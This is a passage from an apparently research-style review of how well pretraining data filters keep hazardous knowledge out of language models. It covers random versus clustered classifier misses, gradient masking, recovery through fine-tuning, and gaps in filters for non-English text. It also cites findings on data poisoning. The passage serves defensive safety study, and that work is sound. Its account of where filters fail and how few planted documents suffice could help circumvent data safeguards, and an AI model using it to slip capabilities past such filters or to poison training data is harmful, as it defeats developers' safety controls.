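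Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found evidence for both halves of the rule. They also trained small models on invented biographies, but varied how much more often some people appeared than others. The models went through a plateau before they learned anything about individuals. An uneven distribution shortened the plateau, but the researchers argue that an even one is best for learning after it. The distribution that produced the most knowledge by the end of training was more uneven when there were more people to learn about or less time to train.

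This only partly supports the rule. Zucchet and colleagues found that models develop the circuits for recalling facts during the plateau. A model trained on a filtered web corpus could develop those circuits from harmless text, so it may not need a cluster of missed documents to get past the plateau.

Systematic misses are therefore more dangerous than random ones when they cluster on linked facts and random misses would leave most facts with too few exposures for the model to learn them. If facts are so common that random misses would let through enough copies of nearly all of them, the model learns less from a blind spot limited to one subfield than it would from random misses.

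### The argument from low sample efficiency

A 2023 forum post proposed leaving text about hacking and dangerous biology out of pretraining data. It argued that a filter with a moderately low miss rate would be enough to reduce dangerous capabilities significantly, because models had very low sample efficiency, meaning that they needed many examples to learn anything.

In the worked example, this argument holds when misses are random and facts are not too common. If a model needs *k* exposures to learn a fact and each fact appears in *n* documents, the miss rate must stay well below *k*/*n*. With *k* = 10, that limit is 10% for 100 documents per fact and 2.5% for 400, so a filter that misses 5% is adequate at 100 documents and nearly useless at 400. The argument also fails if the filter has a blind spot for a whole subfield.

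Sample efficiency is also likely to improve as models grow. Gu and colleagues explain their results by supposing that a model with limited capacity stores whatever most reduces its prediction errors. A rare fact is then not worth storing until the model has enough capacity left over. They predict that the lowest frequency at which a model of size *M* learns a fact is proportional to

1 / *M*^(α + 1)

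where α describes how quickly the model's errors on ordinary web text shrink with size. Their data on web text implied an exponent of 1.28, and the biographies gave 1.15. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) points the same way. Two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far fewer exposures than one with 1 billion to represent facts in a simple, nearly linear form, although its authors caution that they compared only three models.

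Rathi and Radford suggest that very large models might learn a dangerous capability from the few samples a filter misses. Their results don't show this happening. Filtering out medical text became more effective as they increased model size to 1.8 billion parameters, but leading models are much larger.

### Exposure thresholds are not sharp

Models learn facts gradually, whereas the worked example assumes that nine exposures teach a model nothing and ten teach it a fact completely. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports on models with 360 million parameters that had invented facts inserted into their training data. Their accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000, roughly following a logarithmic curve. Kandpal and colleagues found an even slower rise in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, whose accuracy on trivia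 rose from 25% with about ten relevant documents to just above 55% with 10,000.

Individual facts can also depart from the trend. *LMEnt* (2025) checked which facts a model learned and forgot during successive stretches of training. The model learned 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times in a stretch, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) questions whether learning a fact has a clear yes-or-no definition, and instead measures how recall changes with the number of exposures.

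An average can change gradually even if each fact has a sharp threshold, because the thresholds may differ. Gu and colleagues saw abrupt changes with uniform biographies, but expect them to be less visible in ordinary data, where some facts are harder than others. Their experiments also show that learning doesn't depend only on the number of exposures. When biographies made up too small a share of the training text, a small model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times.

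The argument doesn't require a sharp threshold. Let *g*(*k*) be the chance that a model knows a fact after *k* exposures. Where the curve gets steeper, each extra exposure adds more than the last, so concentrating exposures on some facts increases the expected number of facts learned, while doing so where the curve flattens decreases that number. A threshold is an extreme case of a curve that first steepens and then flattens.

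A logarithmic curve flattens from the start, so clustering always reduces the number of facts learned. Suppose that

*g*(*k*) = ln(1 + *k*) / ln(101)

which gives a chance of zero with no exposures and certainty after 100. With 100 documents per fact, random misses now leave the model with about 372 facts, while missing one subfield still leaves it with 50. If isolated facts were all that mattered, random misses would be much worse.

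Tasks that need several linked facts change the result again. The table gives the number of combinations within a subfield for which the model knows every fact:

| Facts a task needs | Combinations known if misses are random | If the filter misses one subfield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 372 | 50 |
| 2 | 3,400 | 1,225 |
| 3 | 20,200 | 19,600 |
| 4 | 88,000 | 230,300 |

When a task needs four or more facts, a model gains more from a subfield the classifier missed than from scattered missed documents, because lacking any one fact makes it fail. Needing every fact creates a threshold even when the model learns each one gradually. How much clustering matters therefore depends heavily on how many facts a dangerous task requires, and that premise has the weakest evidence.

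### One missed handbook

Another objection is that random misses can leave more than fragments of a body of knowledge. A single document, such as a handbook on poultry diseases, can contain all of it.

The worked example puts only one fact in each document. When documents contain many facts, misses can be random across documents and still be clustered by fact. Suppose each subfield has 100 handbooks, and each handbook contains all 50 of the subfield's facts. If the filter misses 5% of handbooks at random, there is a 2.8% chance that at least ten of a given subfield's handbooks get through. The model still learns 28 facts on average, but it now learns them 50 at a time, so it has about a 44% chance of learning at least one complete subfield.

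Missing one handbook is less of a problem, since it may state each fact only once. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), researchers tried to teach a finished model the contents of a small collection of documents, but training on the documents directly was ineffective. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of this work, reports that repeatedly rephrasing the documents soon brought little further improvement. The method that worked generated a large and varied body of text about how the things mentioned in the documents relate to one another. After training on 455 million tokens of this text, the model's accuracy improved 80% as much as it would have if the model had been able to consult the original documents when it answered.

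A single missed handbook is therefore unlikely to be enough for models like these to learn the material. The danger is greater if the filter also misses the lecture notes, summaries and discussions that cover the same material in other words. This is more likely if the filter has a blind spot for the subject than if it misses documents at random. A larger model might need less repetition.

### Filling gaps by inference

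A model might not need to see every fact if it can work out the missing ones. A few scattered facts about poultry diseases, combined with good knowledge of general biology, could add more to the model's knowledge than the worked example accounts for.

Early language models were bad at this kind of inference during training. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes models that could infer that robins fly when the prompt included the statement that a robin is a bird. Seeing the same statement during pretraining did not make them more likely to predict that robins fly. This suggests that a model will not automatically infer what follows from facts it has learned separately.

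The result comes from older models that answered without intermediate steps. A model that reasons in writing can recall one fact, write it down, recall another and then draw a conclusion from both. How well models can combine facts from different documents is a separate question. If they can do it, a model could gain a working body of knowledge even when the filter misses a smaller share of the subfield. Inference probably helps most where the model already knows most of the neighbouring facts, as it would after a partial blind spot.

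Inference also weakens the more basic assumption that the model's knowledge of the target domain must come from documents the filter missed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter correctly kept. If they can, even a filter with perfect recall would not prevent them.

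### Users who already know the rest

Linked facts matter most to a user who depends on the model for everything. An expert who knows 49 of the 50 facts in a subfield may need only the last one from the model, and can put the other 49 into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use knowledge supplied this way.

For this expert, how many facts the model has learned matters more than whether they form a set. If the missing fact is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, a model trained with random misses at 100 documents per fact has a 2.8% chance of having learned it, compared with 5% for a model trained with one missed subfield. Fragments can therefore still do harm, but at this level they are less useful than the complete subfield. At 400 documents per fact, random misses supply the missing fact more than 99% of the time, while the missed subfield still supplies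 it only 5% of the time.

The gap between random misses and missed subfields grows as the user knows less. If an expert lacks two facts from the same subfield, random misses at 100 documents per fact have a 0.08% chance of supplying both, compared with 5% when the classifier misses whole subfields.

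## Experiments on how much missed text a model needs

The worked example assumed that a model needs ten exposures to learn a fact. Researchers have tried two ways of measuring how much exposure a model needs. Some deliberately weaken a filter and test what the model learns from the text that gets through. Others control how often a fact appears in the training data, or count its appearances, and test whether the model knows it.

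Pretraining experiments that weaken a filter have so far used random misses. The researchers choose an error rate and spread the errors evenly over the target domain. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) distinguishes itself from earlier work by using monitors with "systematic blind spots rather than random label noise", but it tests them in reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

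### Reversing a medical filter's decisions at random

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested the effect of random classifier errors by training models of up to 521 million parameters on text from their medical filter at several error rates. They reported the results as a compute slowdown. A slowdown of 100 means that a model trained on unfiltered text could predict medical text as well as the filtered model with a hundredth of the training computation. Without added errors, the slowdown was about 7,000 for their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters.

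The slowdown fell as a power law in the error rate, so doubling the error rate divides the slowdown by the same factor wherever it starts. Going from 1% to 2% would reduce a filter's effect by the same proportion as going from 20% to 40%. The first errors therefore reduce the effect most, and a few more make little difference to a filter that already makes many.

The lowest error rate that Rathi and Radford measured was the classifier's own 11%, so any prediction for a filter with a 1% error rate is an extrapolation. They also reversed the classifier's decisions in both directions. Most of a web corpus isn't medical, so most of the reversals removed harmless tokens rather than letting medical ones through. Losing harmless text can make a model worse at medicine, which would hide part of the effect of the missed medical text.

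When a token filter makes independent errors, the text it misses is thinly scattered. If each decision has a 10% chance of being reversed, the chance that five medical tokens in a row all get through is one in 100,000. A document filter with a blind spot lets through whole documents, with their facts intact. A model can still learn from a single missed token when the filter leaves flagged text readable and only stops the model from learning to predict it. For example, if a drug's name is the only word the filter misses in a sentence about what the drug treats, the model still learns to predict that name from the rest of the sentence.

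Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could work better as models grow, up to some size, and then work worse in very large models. They recommend testing this on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Hiding Spanish stories from a filter

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, ran a similar test with whole documents. They used a language model to translate all of TinyStories, a collection of simple English children's stories, into Spanish. Spanish was the target domain and English the retain domain. Because they knew the language of every story, they could set the filter's recall exactly by hiding a chosen share of the Spanish stories from it, apparently at random. They then trained models with 64 million parameters on the stories that remained after filtering.

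The models' prediction error on Spanish should stay high if the filter works, but it dropped sharply when the filter missed even a small share of the stories.

A small share was still a lot of text, however. The Spanish stories came to 718 million tokens and the English ones to only 466 million, partly because the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was built for English and cuts Spanish into more pieces. The following amounts follow from those totals:

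| Share of Spanish missed | Spanish tokens left | Spanish as a share of the filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 million | 1.5% |
| 5% | 36 million | 7% |
| 20% | 144 million | 24% |
| 40% | 287 million | 38% |

A hazardous subject would be far rarer. If it made up 1% of a corpus, a filter with 99% recall would leave about one token in 10,000 on that subject.

A language is also an unusual body of knowledge because almost every document written in it contains the same parts of it. Any Spanish story has the common verbs, the articles and the word order, so a classifier that misses stories at random lets through thousands of examples of each, which is more than enough. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filtering out a skill requires very high recall when nearly every relevant document contains the same parts of that skill. It is much weaker evidence about a subject made of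 separate facts, most of which appear in only a few documents.

Shilov and colleagues list further limits. Their models are orders of magnitude smaller than leading ones, and they measured prediction error instead of performance on tasks. An average error over all Spanish text could also hide a topic that the model had learned well, which is what a blind spot would produce.

### Gradient routing

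Shilov and colleagues ran the Spanish experiment to test an alternative to filtering that can work even when the classifier misses some of the target text. It builds on gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Training a model involves computing a gradient for each example, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the model's prediction error. Gradient routing blocks or reweights parts of that gradient depending on the kind of example, so that the network learns text from the target domain mainly in a chosen region. The developer deletes that region after training.

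Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on children's stories with a model of 28 million parameters. The target stories were those containing a word such as "forest" or "tree", about 20% of the collection. They labelled only a random part of these stories and treated the rest as harmless. Whenever some target stories went unlabelled, gradient routing raised the model's error on the target stories more than filtering did, and the advantage remained after they retrained the model on 64 target stories. When every target story was labelled, filtering withstood that retraining best. Gradient routing also made the model worse at harmless stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

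### Selective gradient masking, step by step

Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. The original method blocks gradients as they flow back through a few layers, which also disturbs updates to the rest of the network and lets some target-domain information into parameters the developer will keep. Selective gradient masking computes the whole gradient as usual, then sets parts of it to zero in every layer.

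Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the target domain. In the Spanish experiment this was one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of 2,048 hidden units, which process each token separately. A classifier then sorts the training text into three groups, and each group trains the model differently:

| Classifier's verdict | Parameters used to predict the text | Parameters the text changes |
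|---|---|---|
| Target domain | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Retain domain | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Uncertain | All | All |

Because training on the retain group leaves out the reserved parameters, the rest of the network learns to work without them. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes whatever the model stored there.

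In the Spanish experiment, missed stories went into the uncertain group, where they could change the whole network. Even so, with 1% of the Spanish stories missed, the masked model finished with almost as high an error on Spanish as a model trained with a perfect filter. Its English was weaker, about as good as that of a model trained with 99% recall at 80% of the way through its training. When Shilov and colleagues varied recall and the rate of false positives together, masking removed more Spanish than filtering in most cases where recall was below 100%. Its advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish.

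### Absorption

The proposed explanation for this tolerance is absorption, a term from Cloud and colleagues. Training on labelled target-domain text first builds features in the reserved region that are useful for the whole domain. Those features then help predict unlabelled documents from the same domain. The prediction error on these documents is already small, so little training signal is left for the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

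Cloud and colleagues showed the effect on single words in a model with 303 million parameters. During training, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's internal state. Afterward, the words most closely associated with that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

A comparison method gave the target and retain domains separate modules and used only one for each story. Unlabelled target stories therefore went to the retain module, and the target module could not help predict them. The method failed unless every target story was labelled. This also supports the explanation, because the method should fail if absorption depends on the reserved region taking part in the prediction.

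Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They took a masked model trained with perfect labels, showed it new Spanish and English stories with the masking switched off, and measured how strongly each story would change each group of parameters relative to the group's size. Spanish stories mostly affected the reserved parameters and English stories the others. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the ordinary parameters, which by itself would suggest more leakage than the experiments found. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

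In the tests with hidden stories, the labelled stories were a representative sample of the missed ones, which makes absorption easy. These tests don't show whether it would also work for a slice of text that the classifier never recognizes.

### Leakage

To measure how much a masked model learns from missed text, Shilov and colleagues defined leakage. They first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded the error on Spanish at each amount. They could then take a masked model's error and look up how many Spanish tokens would have given an ordinary model the same error. Leakage is this equivalent number divided by the number of tokens the classifier missed:

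leakage = equivalent tokens in ordinary training ÷ missed tokens

When the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but had the same error on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000. Its leakage was 0.965 ÷ 144, or about 0.007. A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a model trained on filtered text learns from the missed tokens in the ordinary way. To match the masked model's error, a filter could miss only 965,000 of the 718 million Spanish tokens, which would require a recall of about 99.87%.

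Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when the classifier missed up to 40% of the Spanish. Leakage was higher in the smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters. This trend is encouraging, but the models span only an eightfold range of sizes, and all are far smaller than commercial models.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on rarer subjects and larger models. Their method gives each specialized domain its own small module, which the developer can switch off. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four specialized domains. Each domain was about 0.25% of the corpus, a much more realistic share than Spanish had. When only part of the specialized text was labelled,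 their method removed the target capabilities far better than filtering did. This suggests that a filter's sensitivity to missed text isn't limited to languages or children's stories.

### Keeping a set share of a skill's examples

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how ability depends on the share of examples that remains. Most of their experiments used models that learn chess from records of games. The skill they withheld was responding to check, which comes up on about 7% of boards. The models read every move, but the researchers trained them to predict only a fraction *f* of the replies to check.

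They compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else and measured the odds that each gave to legal escapes over moves that leave the king in check. The result was close to a weighted average:

odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0)

Here odds(1) is for a model trained on every reply to check, and odds(0) is for a model trained on none. The formula has no adjustable parameters and predicted the log odds of 15 small models with a typical error of 0.039. It also worked for a factual skill, naming the capitals of countries, in models with 7 billion parameters whose training data kept 30% of the examples. The error there was 0.14, less than half the difference between two runs of the same experiment. The formula was much less accurate in other domains, such as the board game Othello and chemical formulas, unless the researchers fitted it to the data.

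If a filter misses 5% of the relevant text, *f* is 0.05. The following table applies the formula to chess models at two levels of general ability, with the odds as a percentage of those of a model trained on every example:

| Share of examples missed by the filter | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 14% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 17% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 30% | 21% |

The weaker model gets most of its limited ability from the rest of the games, so a few missed examples have little effect. For the stronger model, letting through 5% of the examples raises the odds more than fourfold. The results show no sign of a threshold below which missed examples are worthless, although the worked example with separate facts has one.

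This is probably because all the examples teach the same rule. Marosi and Antal found that training on every reply to check at a tenth of the usual weight gave the same competence as training on 10% of the replies at full weight. For this kind of skill, the total amount of missed text matters more than which examples the classifier missed.

This sharing had a limit, which is the closest these experiments come to showing the effect of a systematic miss. A player can sometimes block a check by putting a piece in the way, but never when the attacker is a knight. Marosi and Antal took a small model trained only on games without checks and gave it 3,072 replies to knight checks. The probability it assigned to legal replies to other knight checks rose from 0.57 to 0.90. In positions where the only legal reply was to block, the probability fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35. Training on blocking moves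 instead raised that figure to 0.89.

This evidence suggests that if a filter missed only one kind of example, a model would learn that kind and little else. But the experiment used one small model and one game, and it added the examples after the main training. A more direct test would compare training on 3,072 replies to knight checks with training on the same number of replies to checks of every kind.

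### Text added after pretraining

Experiments that add target-domain text to a finished model also help show how much text is enough. When Marosi and Antal restored the withheld replies to check, their most advanced chess models learned the skill with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3.1–7.5% counting the 50 preceding steps of ordinary training that restarted the optimizer. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty as to learn the real one, so their general knowledge of chess had prepared them for this skill in particular.

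Better models also needed less missed text to reach the target level of skill. The researchers compare each model with one that is equally good at everything else but had all the examples, and measure progress by how far that second model's skill exceeds the target. In chess and web text, each additional unit of this gap, in log odds, cut the data needed about tenfold. If the same holds during pretraining, a model learns more from a missed document it reads late in training than from one it reads early.

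Glarou and Jaggi filtered medicine out of the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. After training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. When they added a defence that trains the model against medical text during pretraining, it needed 2.09 million tokens.

These figures overstate how easily a filtered model recovers medical knowledge. The unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning the vocabulary and style of research papers. By contrast, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia without its biology articles, and it needed 85 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered model. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on 300 million tokens of target-domain papers did not fully restore the filtered models' test scores.

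Fine-tuning also adds its text all at once at the end, while the text a filter misses is spread throughout pretraining. Shilov and colleagues cite 2024 studies by Kim and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues as evidence that adding text afterwards may be less effective than including it from the start. The number of fine-tuning tokens is therefore not a safe estimate of how many missed tokens a model can tolerate.

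### Counting exposures per fact

Studies of single facts avoid some of these problems because they count how often each fact appears in training. The most controlled studies insert invented facts a known number of times, so the model cannot have learned them elsewhere. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, small models learned quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper compares this with Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), who found that 1,000 exposures led to nearly perfect memorization in artificial data with many repetitions and a fixed document structure.

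At these rates, a filter with high recall can still let through enough text to matter. If 1,000 documents state a fact, a filter with 95% recall leaves 50 exposures on average, which is on the steep part of the curve. Leaving only five would take 99.5% recall. However, both experiments used artificial facts, and larger models seem to need fewer exposures.

Models appear to need many more documents to learn facts from ordinary text, though overcounting in studies such as Kandpal and colleagues' may explain part of the gap. Their experiment with deleted documents is close to a test of a filter that removes every document about certain facts. It shows that the documents mattered, but not how many the filter could have missed before the model learned the answers anyway.

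Unlike the experiments with weakened filters, exposure counts apply to blind spots as well as to random misses. A developer who knew how many copies of each fact a filter had let through could use a curve of learning against exposure count to estimate which facts the model would learn, whatever caused the misses. The estimate would be rough, because learning also depends on the facts' share of the training text.

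### A constant number of poisoned documents

Data poisoning means deliberately planting documents that make a model misbehave. *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that the number of documents an attacker needs stays roughly the same as models and their training sets grow. Shilov and colleagues apply this result to mislabelled documents and conclude that larger models need more accurate classifiers.

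Suppose that 500 missed documents about veterinary medicine were enough to teach a model something a developer wanted to keep out. In a corpus with 100,000 such documents, the filter would need a recall above 99.5%. In a corpus ten times as large, with a million such documents, it would need a recall above 99.95%. At the same recall, the filter would let through ten times as many documents from the larger corpus, but 500 would still be enough to teach the model.

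The analogy between poison and missed text is loose, though. An attacker writes every poisoned document to teach the same behaviour, whereas documents that a filter misses at random teach many different facts and may repeat none of them often enough for a model to learn it. A model could therefore learn one behaviour from a constant number of documents and still need far more to learn a body of knowledge. The analogy fits better when a blind spot lets through many documents that repeat the same few facts.

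The poisoning result also seems to conflict with the finding that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Marosi and Antal's results suggest how both could be true. As their models improved, the gap between those trained with and without a skill's examples widened, because the models trained with the examples improved more. But the improved models also needed less text to catch up if they had been trained without the examples. A filter's measured effect could therefore grow from one generation of models to the next while the number of documents it can safely miss shrinks.

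## Text in other languages

In the experiments with weakened filters, the misses were spread evenly over the target domain, but a filter built from English examples misses mostly text in other languages. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, note that less than half of the content on the internet is in English. A developer who filters only the English part of a multilingual model's training data could therefore leave much of the target domain in that data. The harm depends on how often each fact appears in the missed languages, and on whether the model can use a fact in one language after learning it in another.

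### Where an English filter fails

A blocklist matches strings of characters, so it catches a foreign word only if the spelling is the same. "Mastitis", an inflammation of the udder, has the same spelling in English, Spanish and German. But "laminitis", a hoof disease, is "fourbure" in French and "Hufrehe" in German, and an English blocklist contains neither. Some technical strings, such as Latin species names and laboratory product codes, are the same in almost every language. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* includes *Ixodes ricinus*, the Latin name of a common tick. A research paper in German may therefore contain enough listed terms to reach the classifier, while a popular German article on the same subject may contain none.

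The classifier relies on an encoder, a pretrained network that turns text into numbers, and an encoder trained mostly on English represents other languages poorly. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found that two English encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, split the average Basque word into about 2.6 tokens, compared with 1.8 for a multilingual encoder. BERT and T5, another English model, also replaced many tokens in some non-Latin scripts with a placeholder for unknown text, which erases the differences between words.

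The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was trained only on English examples, so it could link a French word to the target domain only if the encoder already represented that word much like its English equivalent.

O'Brien and colleagues examined two randomly chosen documents that the two-stage filter had removed from FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. One was a harmless set of exercises in translating English into French, with sentences about vector graphics and drought monitoring. They suggest that FLAN's many translation exercises may cause false positives because the classifier is English-only. A single document is weak evidence, and its English half could have triggered the filter. But FLAN supplied 17% of the tokens in the last stage of training, so a tendency to remove translation exercises could affect a lot of harmless text.

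The team's very low threshold makes such false positives more likely. But documents wholly in another language will usually contain too few listed terms to reach the classifier. The two-stage filter should therefore miss most documents wholly in another language and wrongly remove some that mix another language with English.

### Evidence on accuracy by language

Few published sources report recall by language for filters that remove text on hazardous subjects, so most of the evidence is indirect. Blevins and Zettlemoyer compared how well English and multilingual encoders label parts of speech in dozens of languages. When they left the encoders unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, the English encoder RoBERTa scored an average of 12.5 points below the multilingual encoder XLM-R. When they fine-tuned both encoders on labelled examples from those languages, the gap shrank to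 2.65 points.

This suggests that labelled examples can make up for much of an English encoder's weakness. But recognizing a scientific subject may be harder, because it depends more on rare vocabulary than on grammar.

A developer without expert labels could ask a large language model to label documents in other languages, but these models also tend to be weaker outside English. In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models a quiz about Harry Potter in 16 languages. The models did best in English and much worse in languages with little training text, such as Bengali and Amharic. Judging what a document is about may take less knowledge than answering a quiz, so label quality might not fall as much.

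Messmer and colleagues show that classifiers can work in other languages if each language has its own training examples. They wanted to select well-structured, informative documents rather than remove a subject, but the method is the same. For each of 20 languages, they trained a separate classifier on up to 80,000 positive examples, such as exam questions and human-written answers, and an equal number of random web documents. They tried a simple classifier based on short word sequences and another that used XLM-R to represent the text. In each language, they kept a chosen percentage of the highest-scoring documents, so scores did not have to be comparable across languages.

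They then trained models with a billion parameters on the selected text. Their method matched the baseline's MMLU score with as little as 15% of the training tokens. This is good evidence that the classifiers found useful text, but it does not measure recall. A quality filter can discard many good documents and still improve a model, whereas a filter meant to remove a subject might, with the same error rate, let through enough text for a model to learn it.

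Hazardous subjects also have fewer labelled examples. Messmer and colleagues could use existing collections of questions and conversations in dozens of languages, whereas *Deep Ignorance* relied on expert-selected papers in English. A quality filter could make the blind spot worse if it favours informative documents in languages that the subject filter doesn't cover, because it may increase the share of technical text in those languages, including text from the target domain.

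### Foreign text in English corpora

Training a model only on English avoids most of this problem, but "English" corpora contain other languages too. Blevins and Zettlemoyer ran a language classifier over every line of five common English corpora and a sample of a sixth, C4. They estimated that each corpus contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of non-English text, always less than 1% of the total. C4 contained some even though its makers had used a classifier to exclude other languages.

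About 0.22% of T5's training data, which came from C4, was not in English. At that rate, the 500 billion tokens of English web text in *Deep Ignorance* would include 1.1 billion tokens in other languages. If 1% of those were about the target domain, there would be 11 million non-English tokens about it, divided among many languages.

These traces are enough to teach a model something about the languages themselves. RoBERTa did better in languages that were more common in its training data. For the larger version, the correlation was 0.67 on the parts-of-speech test with an unchanged encoder. Similarity to English predicted performance less well. As with the Spanish stories, this result may not hold for separate technical facts.

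Multilingual corpora also contain documents that mix languages. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined the training data of Google's language model PaLM. They divided the data into passages of up to 2,048 tokens and found that 1.4% contained both English and another language. About 0.34% of all passages contained at least one sentence and its translation, for a total of more than 30 million translation pairs across 44 languages.

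Of 100 passages that the detector labelled as English and French, 55 had no translated content. Some cited foreign names or titles, and others had unrelated text in both languages on the same web page. A filter that scores documents in chunks can catch such a document if its English part belongs to the target domain.

The translation pairs helped smaller versions of PaLM learn to translate. A one-billion-parameter version trained without them scored 7.4 points lower on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, when it translated from widely used languages into English without examples in the prompt. An eight-billion-parameter version trained without them scored only about two to three points lower in several tests.

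However, translating a passage in the prompt is easier than recalling a fact learned in another language. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing bilingual text lowered BLEU translation scores by 56% but accuracy on cross-lingual questions by less than 10%. Any ability the models had to answer those questions came mostly from something other than bilingual text.

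### Whether facts cross between languages

Controlled experiments suggest that facts cross between languages poorly. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* tested this by inserting 2,048 invented facts into the training data of bilingual models. One fact, for example, concerned a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared in each language about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times, in every combination. The researchers then fitted a line to the models' accuracy in language A:

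accuracy = α + β_A × exposures in A + β_B × exposures in B

The ratio β_B/β_A is the value of a foreign exposure relative to a native one. A ratio of 100% would mean the model learns a fact equally well from either language. The table shows the measured ratios, averaged over both directions, and the number of foreign exposures that would equal ten native ones.

| Languages and model size | Value of a foreign exposure | Foreign exposures worth ten native ones |
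|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic, 360 million parameters | 0.9% | about 1,100 |
| English and Russian, 360 million parameters | 1.9% | about 530 |
| English and Arabic, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% | about 170 |

The conversions are rough because accuracy does not rise in a straight line with the number of exposures. The ratio for English and Arabic was more than six times as high in the larger model as in the smaller one. Even the larger model was tiny by current commercial standards, so the barrier may be lower still in commercial models.

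To find the cause, the researchers trained models on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to their tokens. Almost no knowledge transferred between the copies, even in a 7-billion-parameter model. The barrier largely disappeared when the copies shared half of each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. Replacing Arabic words with English dictionary equivalents, but keeping Arabic grammar and word order, raised the value of a foreign-language exposure from 0.9% to 12.6% in the smaller model.

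Separate tokens are therefore a major cause of the barrier, though not the only one. Facts might transfer more easily into English from Spanish or Portuguese, which share its alphabet and many technical words, but the experiments did not include either language. Sharing only part of the vocabulary between English and Arabic did little to reduce the barrier.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested real facts instead of invented ones. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian, then tested it on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, by having it choose among five plausible answers. In one version, they deleted every Persian sentence that named the subject of a fact, so the model could have learned these facts only from English. They looked at the facts the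 model knew in English.

On those facts, the model trained on all the Persian text was right in Persian 59.7% of the time. The model trained without the deleted sentences was right 39.9% of the time, and an English model with no Persian training 27.5%. English knowledge therefore accounts for roughly two-fifths of the first model's improvement over the English model.

The amount of text removed does not explain the drop. Deleting a similar amount at random, while keeping every sentence about the tested subjects and answers, left the score at 61.6%. Deleting only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer lowered it to 48.9%. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned the remaining associations from neighbouring sentences.

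This is more transfer than the experiments with invented facts would suggest, but the number of exposures could explain the difference. Half of the globally known subjects appeared at least 196,000 times in the English data. Even if the model learned only 1% as much from an English exposure as from a Persian one, that many could teach it something it could use in Persian. Facts whose subjects appeared fewer than 1,000 times hardly transferred. The experiment also tested transfer from a dominant language to a newer one, while the question with a filter's blind spot is usually whether facts transfer in the opposite direction.

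Commercial models also show a barrier. Chua and colleagues translated each MMLU question and each of its answer options into a randomly chosen European language, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% in English to 68.6%. Part of this drop occurred because models tend to avoid non-English answers. They scored above their English level when only a wrong option was in another language. Chua and colleagues also found that several models translated nearly as well as Google Translate, so the models could handle several languages in a prompt and still fail to connect them with stored facts.

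Further training can help a model use knowledge across languages. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on general Wikipedia text in a mixture of five languages, scores on the Harry Potter quiz rose, even in 11 languages outside the mixture. A keyword search suggested that the text contained nothing about Harry Potter, so the training probably made existing knowledge easier to use. Similar training could help a filtered model use, in English, facts it had learned from foreign-language text that the filter missed, even if the new training text contained nothing about the target domain.

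### When a missed language matters

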